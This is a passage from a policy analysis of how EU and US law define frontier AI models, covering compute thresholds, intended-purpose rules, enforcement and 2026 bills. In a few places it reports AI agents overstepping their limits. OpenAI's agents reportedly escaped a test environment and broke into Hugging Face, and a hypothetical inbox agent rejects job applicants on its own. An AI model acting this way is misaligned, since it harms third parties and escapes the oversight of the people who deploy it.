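| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training a larger model that the developer distils |
| | Training helper models, such as one that scores the main model's answers |

The annex does not mention by name reinforcement learning, which has become a major part of building a model. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems and its developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. The attempts seem to count as private synthetic data, so the computing used to produce them, including the failed ones, should be counted. The developer can leave out the computing used to train the model that scores the attempts, because it is a helper model.

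Developers can estimate the total with either of the two methods from the first section. For the hardware method, suppose a company runs 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The Commission puts the H100's top speed at 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that, the total is 10^4 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company has to notify the Commission. If they average 35 percent, the total is about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company doesn't have to notify it.

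The architecture method uses the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, plus the computing for any synthetic data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

- Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The model then writes 6 trillion tokens of practice answers. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
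- The developer keeps the best tenth and trains the model on those 600 billion tokens, which adds 6 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^11, or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The total is just under 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is above the threshold. It would be below the threshold, at about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if the developer could leave out the compute used for the answers it discarded.

The estimation rules allow a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer that honestly estimates 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips do lower-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it can reach the 10^25 threshold in fewer chip-hours.

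### Which models are in the tier

Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, apart from trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation. The notifications are not public either, so outsiders can only estimate which models exceed 10^25 FLOP. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues used estimates by Epoch AI to put the number at eight, from seven developers.

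There are some signs that the AI Office keeps its own working list. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions in the first formal requests for information in August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the Commission's new powers, says that OpenAI has also filed an incident report with the Commission. Only providers in the higher tier must report serious incidents, so OpenAI presumably believes at least one of its models is in that tier.

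The missing list matters most to companies that modify other people's models, because their duties can depend on whether the original model carries systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only talk to providers about compliance. It still prefers to start with talks, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If talks fail, it can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers.

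The AI Office has used its power to demand information. In August it sent requests to more than 30 providers, Cornelißen reports. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most requests went to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission at first would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office had asked about security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other organisations over the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

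Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The Commission's guidelines partly answer this, because a provider must manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. If the agents ran on a new version of a model already on the market, the Commission can argue that the test fell within that lifecycle. Its case is weaker if they ran on an entirely new model, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before release. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the notification rule, which requires developers to report a model while they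 are still training it.

A Commission spokesperson said on September 11 that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". As of early December, it does not appear to have done so or to have fined any provider under these rules. It is still drafting the detailed procedure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

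Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, and the New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit in September. This small staff would also have to examine rebuttals and look for undeclared models.

### How well the two standards work together

A fixed figure lets a company know before training whether the extra duties will apply, but it goes out of date, and the Commission has to notice and change it. The relative standard adjusts automatically as the best models improve, but a company cannot know before training whether its model will meet it, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

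A deeper problem with the relative standard is that it measures a model's rank, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. A model released in 2028 with the same ability might be far behind the leaders, and its developer could argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. It would still be as dangerous to the hospital, unless better models had improved the hospital's defences in the meantime.

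A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 has no procedure for contesting it years later, after the model has fallen behind newer ones. Providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment every six months, and it is hard to see why only they should have that right.

The Act has remedies for both kinds of misclassification, but the remedy for over-inclusion is likely to work better. A developer whose harmless model exceeds 10^25 FLOP knows the model well and has a strong incentive to show that it is harmless. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, the Commission has to find it, and its developer has little incentive to help.

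In December 2023, Bommasani's group at Stanford University suggested basing the tier on a model's demonstrated market impact instead. Lawmakers made compute the default but kept market impact among the criteria for designation. The Stanford approach would not depend on how efficiently a developer trains its models, and it would exclude large models that hardly anyone uses. It suits the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe, which grow with the number of users.

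Market impact is a much less suitable measure for catastrophic misuse, since a single user may be enough to cause it. If a company sold twenty customers a model that is very good at hacking, the model could have almost no measurable market impact. Like the number of users, market impact can be measured only after release.

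## The EU's intended-purpose test applied to general-purpose systems

The AI Act also regulates finished products, and the main test is what a product is for. The compute used to train a chatbot's underlying model does not affect whether the chatbot is *high-risk*, the category with the Act's most demanding rules for systems. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the Act's risk categories in 2021, and the Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models later. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and most AI products did one job.

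Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside check before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

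The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling it, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry out this check themselves.

### A test that the supplier largely writes

Article 3(12) defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider specifies in documents and marketing. Misuse falls outside that purpose by definition, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

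The intended-purpose test works well for a product with a single use. A company that sells a CV sorter can hardly describe it as anything else, and regulators can use that description to decide what to check, such as whether the sorter scores women lower than equally qualified men.

A chatbot that can rank job applicants can also plan a holiday, and nothing in its design makes either task its purpose. If its intended purpose included everything it can do, the supplier would have to assess it for marking exams and scoring loan applications, although most customers want help with their emails. But if the intended purpose includes only the uses the supplier has written down, the supplier can leave out hiring even though the chatbot can still rank applicants just as well.

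Article 3(66) of the Act defines a *general-purpose AI system* as one that runs on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. *Recital 100*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system must be able to serve these purposes because the model is part of it. ChatGPT qualifies, but a parcel company's chatbot that runs on the same model and only answers questions about deliveries does not.

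Article 3(66) defines general-purpose systems by their capabilities. Such a system can be capable of many of the uses in Annex III without being high-risk for any of them, because Annex III covers only systems intended for those uses.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that advertises a chatbot for "any task" and never mentions hiring would therefore have a high-risk system.

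The European Commission would disregard an exclusion in a supplier's terms of service if the supplier's examples or general marketing promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the supplier's materials.

A supplier could challenge this reading in court, because the Act puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, while the draft relies on foreseeability to bring uses within that purpose. The Commission could reasonably answer that using a system for hiring is not misuse if the supplier never ruled it out. That answer wouldn't work against a supplier that did rule it out, and the draft gives every supplier a strong reason to do so.

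The guidelines are not binding. The consultation on them closed on July 23, 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which sets out who takes over a supplier's duties when a system's purpose changes.

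### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a supplier sells subscriptions to a general chatbot. In its terms, help pages and advertising, the supplier forbids using the chatbot for hiring or other high-risk purposes, and says customers must not turn it into a high-risk system. An employer with 2,000 applicants still uses the chatbot to score every CV, then interviews the top 100.

1. The chatbot was not high-risk when the supplier sold it, because the supplier consistently excluded such uses.
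2. Evaluating job applicants is a listed use in Annex III. By using the chatbot for this, the employer has changed its intended purpose.
3. Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. It needs no technical change to the chatbot for this to happen. The employer is also the *deployer*, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system, and has a deployer's duties too.
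4. The supplier stops being the provider of that particular system. Normally it would still have to help the employer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which shows the amended law, lists technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

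The employer can test the chatbot's scores on past applicants, but it can't document the training data of a model whose internals it has never seen. It probably can't comply, so the lawful course is to stop using the chatbot for hiring and buy a tool made for that purpose.

The employer may have some claim to information. Unless the open-source exemption applies, the supplier of the underlying model must write documentation for companies that build on it, even if the supplier bans high-risk uses. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system or model for it. Because that paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, a literal reading could reimpose much of what the supplier avoided in step 4. Lawmakers probably did not intend Article 25(4) to cancel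 the exemption they had set out two paragraphs earlier.

The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so having a recruiter make the final decision would not exempt the employer's system. Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only do preparatory work for a listed use. A system that only summarises each CV might qualify, but one that scores applicants probably would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

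If the supplier's website also shows a recruiter pasting in fifty CVs and getting back a shortlist, then under the draft guidelines the chatbot was high-risk from the start, regardless of the terms. The supplier has the duties of a provider, and the employer has only those of a deployer. The employer should keep a copy of the web page as evidence.

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", and a supplier that relied on its terms will not have classified the chatbot as high-risk. An authority might therefore try to hold the employer responsible. The better reading is that the employer did not change the chatbot's purpose, because the supplier had advertised it for hiring.

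The table compares these cases with two others.

| What the supplier's documents say | High-risk when sold? | Provider of the hiring system | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude all high-risk uses throughout | No | Employer | No help under Article 25(2) |
| The terms exclude hiring, but the advertising promotes it | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Supplier | All of a provider's duties |
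| They present the chatbot as useful for anything and never mention hiring | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Supplier | All of a provider's duties |
| They present it only as a customer-service tool and never mention hiring | Probably not | Employer | Documents, known failures and access for testing |

In the last case, the supplier honestly described a narrow product but did not forbid high-risk uses. It owes the employer more help than the supplier in the first case, which added a sentence forbidding them.

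### Harder cases: office assistants and agents

Whether an employer has changed a system's purpose is often less obvious. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two companies that license the same general-purpose system. One builds a recruiting tool that sends CVs to the system with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. This company clearly becomes a provider. The other gives all its staff a general assistant. Its personnel department still ranks applicants by hand, but some employees use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this second company has become a provider.

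The same problem arises at a university whose teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work themselves. If authorities set a low threshold, many ordinary customers could become providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr argues would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A high threshold would let an employer build a ranking process from many small requests, none of which looks like a hiring tool.

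Agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, fit the test worst. A manager might tell an agent to clear a crowded inbox, and the agent might sort the job applications it finds there and reject some of them, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The think tank CERRE (2025) had already warned that agents do not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk system and general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess systems, but do not settle who is responsible for such an agent.

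### New dates and a new supervisor

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The rules for Annex III uses, including hiring, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for products under EU safety law apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the employer in the example would not yet become a provider. Laws on discrimination and personal data still apply.

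A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030 even if its design has not changed. The exemption could matter a lot for chatbots, but the amendments do not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. A supplier that replaces the model several times a year would have trouble arguing that the design had stayed the same.

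The list of high-risk uses did not change. The Commission reviewed it in May 2026 and found no immediate need for amendments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The amendments do change who supervises general-purpose systems. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of a system if the system's provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, products under EU safety law, and certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. The AI Office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other providers, as well as customers who only use a system.

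If the chatbot's supplier also made the model, the hiring example would therefore have two supervisors. The AI Office would decide whether the supplier's marketing contradicted its terms, and a national authority would decide whether the employer had become a provider. Both would in effect be deciding the chatbot's intended purpose. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a supplier, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. But the amendments do not appear to specify whose view of the intended purpose prevails.

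### Who should carry the duties

The argument for putting the duties on the employer is that it chose the use. It knows which jobs it is filling, can compare the chatbot's scores with its own judgement of the applicants, and can stop using the tool. A supplier with millions of customers may not know that any of them are hiring. CERRE, Schnurr's think tank, says in presenting his work on Article 25 that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr also warns against turning too many customers into providers, so this principle doesn't justify putting every duty on employers.

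The strongest opposing source is the Act itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85* reproduces the lawmakers' view that suppliers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems to ensure "a fair sharing of responsibilities". The recital allows for exceptions elsewhere in the Act, so the exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses does not contradict it. But the exemption weakens the recital's purpose, because the supplier usually knows most about the system's faults. For example, a supplier may already know that its model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, while an employer would have to run a careful experiment to find out.

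*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article on dividing these duties, starts from the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the hiring example, these principles lead to different answers. The employer controls the use, while the supplier has the technical capability. Both benefit, and both could have foreseen that someone would use a chatbot to rank applicants.

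Lawmakers could have removed the exemption in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that the Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to model providers and make breaches punishable. The final law adds suppliers of AI models to Article 25(4) and introduces fines, but keeps the exemption in Article 25(2). A supplier that fails to cooperate can now be fined, so it has more reason to forbid high-risk uses.

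The same amendments use a different test for systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned the sale of a system if making such images is its intended purpose. The ban also applies if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the ban just by forbidding such images in its terms.

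That test would be harder to apply to hiring. A filter can recognise a nude picture, but a request to rank fifty people might concern job applicants, a football squad or the characters in a novel. The employer should therefore carry most of the duties. The exemption is much harder to defend for information the supplier already has, such as a list of known failures, because sharing it takes little effort. Giving an employer technical access for testing takes more work, and a supplier that has forbidden use in hiring has a better case for refusing it.

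## United States federal definitions, from the 2023 order to the 2026 bills

No federal statute in the United States puts special duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which they can issue and revoke quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in three state laws and several federal proposals.

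### The dual-use foundation model

Executive Order 14110 applied to a *dual-use foundation model*, meaning a foundation model that is useful for ordinary work but could also do serious harm. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
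- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of dangerous capabilities. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit security flaws in a wide range of computer systems, or escape human control by deceiving people. The list followed the words "such as", so other capabilities could count too.

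A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas may still be able to do so, and users often find ways around such refusals. The European Commission later took the same view of models with systemic risk. The phrase about easy modification also covered capabilities that a model would show only after a little extra training. The order did not specify how much training still counted as easy modification.

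The EU first determines whether a model is general, then separately whether it belongs in the higher tier. The American definition combined the two questions, so it excluded broadly capable but harmless models. It also excluded dangerous models with 8 billion parameters. Excluding small models may have seemed safe in 2023, but developers have since learned to make them much more capable, partly through distillation.

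The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their training plans, say how they protected their models from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests. But a company planning a training run can't know whether the finished model will be good at designing weapons. The order therefore told the department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied temporary ones:

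- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

Counting integer operations stopped developers from avoiding the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The temporary conditions applied to any model above these figures, so nobody had to prove that a model was dangerous, but developers did not have to report a dangerous model that fell below them.

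Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of its top speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. A company that could train a reportable model in about a month would therefore also have a reportable cluster.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, but it had not finalised them when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

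### Where 10^26 came from

The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. The figure had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. As an example of a simple rule, they suggested that regulators treat any foundation model trained with more than that amount of compute as potentially dangerous. They had not found that dangerous capabilities appear at that level.

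Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than any other model known at the time. The American threshold was five times that amount, and the EU's, 10^25 FLOP, is half of it. The Americans were preparing for the next generation of models, while the Europeans wanted to cover the best existing one.

A dense model reaches 10^26 operations with roughly a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is 1.02 × 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the first released model to reach 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, a month after the order ended. Companies had to report during training, so xAI may have had to report Grok 3 while the order was still in force.

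The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure. That criticism is fair, but the figure wasn't a bad choice for the order's purpose, because reporting cost little compared with a training run of that size and the Commerce Department could change the figure whenever it learned more. Lawmakers later copied it into statutes, where it is harder to justify because statutes are slower to amend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills back to Biden's order.

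### What the biological threshold would catch

Developers of biological models use much less compute than developers of chatbots, which probably explains why their threshold was a thousand times lower. These four models learn from the sequences of proteins or DNA:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (2022) | Meta | 15 billion | about 7 × 10^22 | No |
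| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 100 billion | about 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | EvolutionaryScale | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | Arc Institute and partners | 40 billion | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The figures for ESM3 and Evo 2 follow from what their developers published. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 FLOP.

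When Biden signed the order, no model had crossed the general threshold, but one had already crossed the biological threshold. Its developers were in China, so the American government could not easily demand reports from them. The order applied more clearly to ESM3, which an American company announced in June 2024. Evo 2 was released the month after the order was revoked.

Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous these models are. Evo 2 used 22 times the threshold, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to make misuse harder. ESM-2 fell below the threshold even though its training data included viral proteins. A rule based on training data could have separated the two models, but officials would have had to decide which sequences are dangerous and check what each developer used.

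The word "primarily" left another gap. A developer could add enough ordinary text to DNA data that biological data no longer made up most of the training set, which would raise the threshold a thousandfold to 10^26.

Even so, the biological threshold covered models that most other rules do not. The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models do not meet the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, and they are far below the 10^26 threshold in two federal proposals from 2026, the Great American AI Act draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

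### Model weights as an export

In its last days in office, the Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold in an export rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. A company would have needed a licence to send the *weights* (trained parameters) of a closed model above that threshold to most countries, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, since anyone abroad could already download them. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because withholding them would have achieved little. Unlike most compute thresholds, this exemption would have adjusted automatically, expanding as open-weight models improved.

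In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records that the administration promised a replacement. A year later, when the Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using two models, it had no export category for model weights.

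### How the government acted in 2026 without a public definition

Anthropic gave a small group access to its Mythos model in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An agreement with a named company needs no legal definition of a frontier model, but it covers only the companies that sign.

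Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduces the term "covered frontier model" but gives no figure for compute, parameters or revenue. Officials must instead develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to be covered.

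A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The order makes all of this voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

The order tests capability directly, so it can cover a small distilled model that is good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the cutoff. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's definition also included weapons and loss of control. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

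Because the framework is secret, developers also can't classify their own models, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats two companies alike. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That is broader than the cyber test in the order, and the secrecy may explain the confusion. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

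The government took its most forceful action without using the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, and they returned on July 1.

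Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how the letter worked. Under export law, officials can inform a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not define a wider class. It cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its restrictions covered foreign nationals of every country, including those in the United States who were not permanent residents.

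Because the order names a model instead of setting a threshold, it can't accidentally cover a harmless competitor, and the developer knows exactly which models it covers. But a competitor's equally dangerous model remains unrestricted until a separate letter covers it, and a successor under a new name may need another letter. Developers also can't predict a restriction, because there is no published test.

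It is also unclear whether the letter was lawful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Sending a company a model's weights would probably count as a release, but people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers. Commerce could argue that providing answers also counts, because a competitor could collect a huge number of them and use them for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak. Under existing rules, releasing a program in the form that computers run is not an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards to the original code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court on June 23.

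Three days later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared the model for wide release. When the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI began, the administration reportedly had not finished its framework for identifying such models.

Critics across the political spectrum call the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies, describes the June order as a licensing regime that was voluntary only in name. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, calls the system arbitrary. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects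 that a president can use secret standards to favour some companies and punish others. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

A published definition would still leave some discretion. The European Commission can designate models individually, but it must apply published criteria. Anthropic had no comparable criteria to argue about.

### Whom the 2026 bills would cover

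As of early December, Congress had not passed any of the bills on frontier AI. The most detailed tests are in two related proposals that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on together.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, matches California's definition of a frontier model, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish a safety framework, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the federal definition could have decided whether some developers had any such duties.

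The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, kept the 10^26 threshold but changed the test for developers. The bill tracker PolicyRisk says that the total includes a model's original training and major updates. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) sets out two higher tiers, each with a revenue condition and a spending condition:

- A *large* developer has gross revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
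- A *very large* developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development.

Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. Licensed independent organisations would assess the safety practices of very large developers.

The table applies the July text and the Great American AI Act draft to four imaginary companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

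| Revenue | Spending on AI development | Large under the Great American AI Act draft? | Tier under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $300 million | Yes | Below large |
| $60 million | $3 billion | No | Large |
| $20 million | $3 billion | No | Below large |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Very large |

The July FRONTIER Act handles the company in the second row better, which has little revenue but spends heavily on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for a spending test applies well to such a company. But the third company spends just as much and avoids the large tier because it has hardly any customers. If the purpose is to find companies that can build dangerous models, it is hard to see why the bill also needs a revenue condition. A company that spends $3 billion on AI can afford to comply, so the condition does not seem necessary even if it is meant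 to identify companies that can pay for compliance.

In the text posted by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's definition of spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for the cost. This prevents a company from moving below the threshold by spreading the cost of a data centre over several years. Money spent on safety testing also brings a company closer to the stricter tier. The effect is small for a company that spends billions on chips, but lawmakers could easily exclude such testing.

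The July summary also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. These categories closely resemble the dangerous capabilities in Biden's 2023 order, which helped determine which models met the order's definition. The FRONTIER Act instead defines the models it covers by compute and company size, and uses the list to describe the harms developers must guard against.

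Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government gets involved:

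- Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before any use, including use by the company's own staff.

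Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. The bill would cover unreleased research models, which the EU's definition can miss. A company that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research would still have to let the government test it.

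The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development. Officials can limit inputs, such as chips or training compute, before a training run begins. Limiting capabilities requires repeated tests during development, which is presumably one reason for placing evaluators inside the companies. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A compute threshold written into the bill today could be badly out of date by then.

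### Anthropic's 10^25 draft and the start-up objection

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would cover large developers' models from 10^25 operations, which is the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Measured by compute, Anthropic's draft would therefore cover more models than Obernolte and Trahan's bill.

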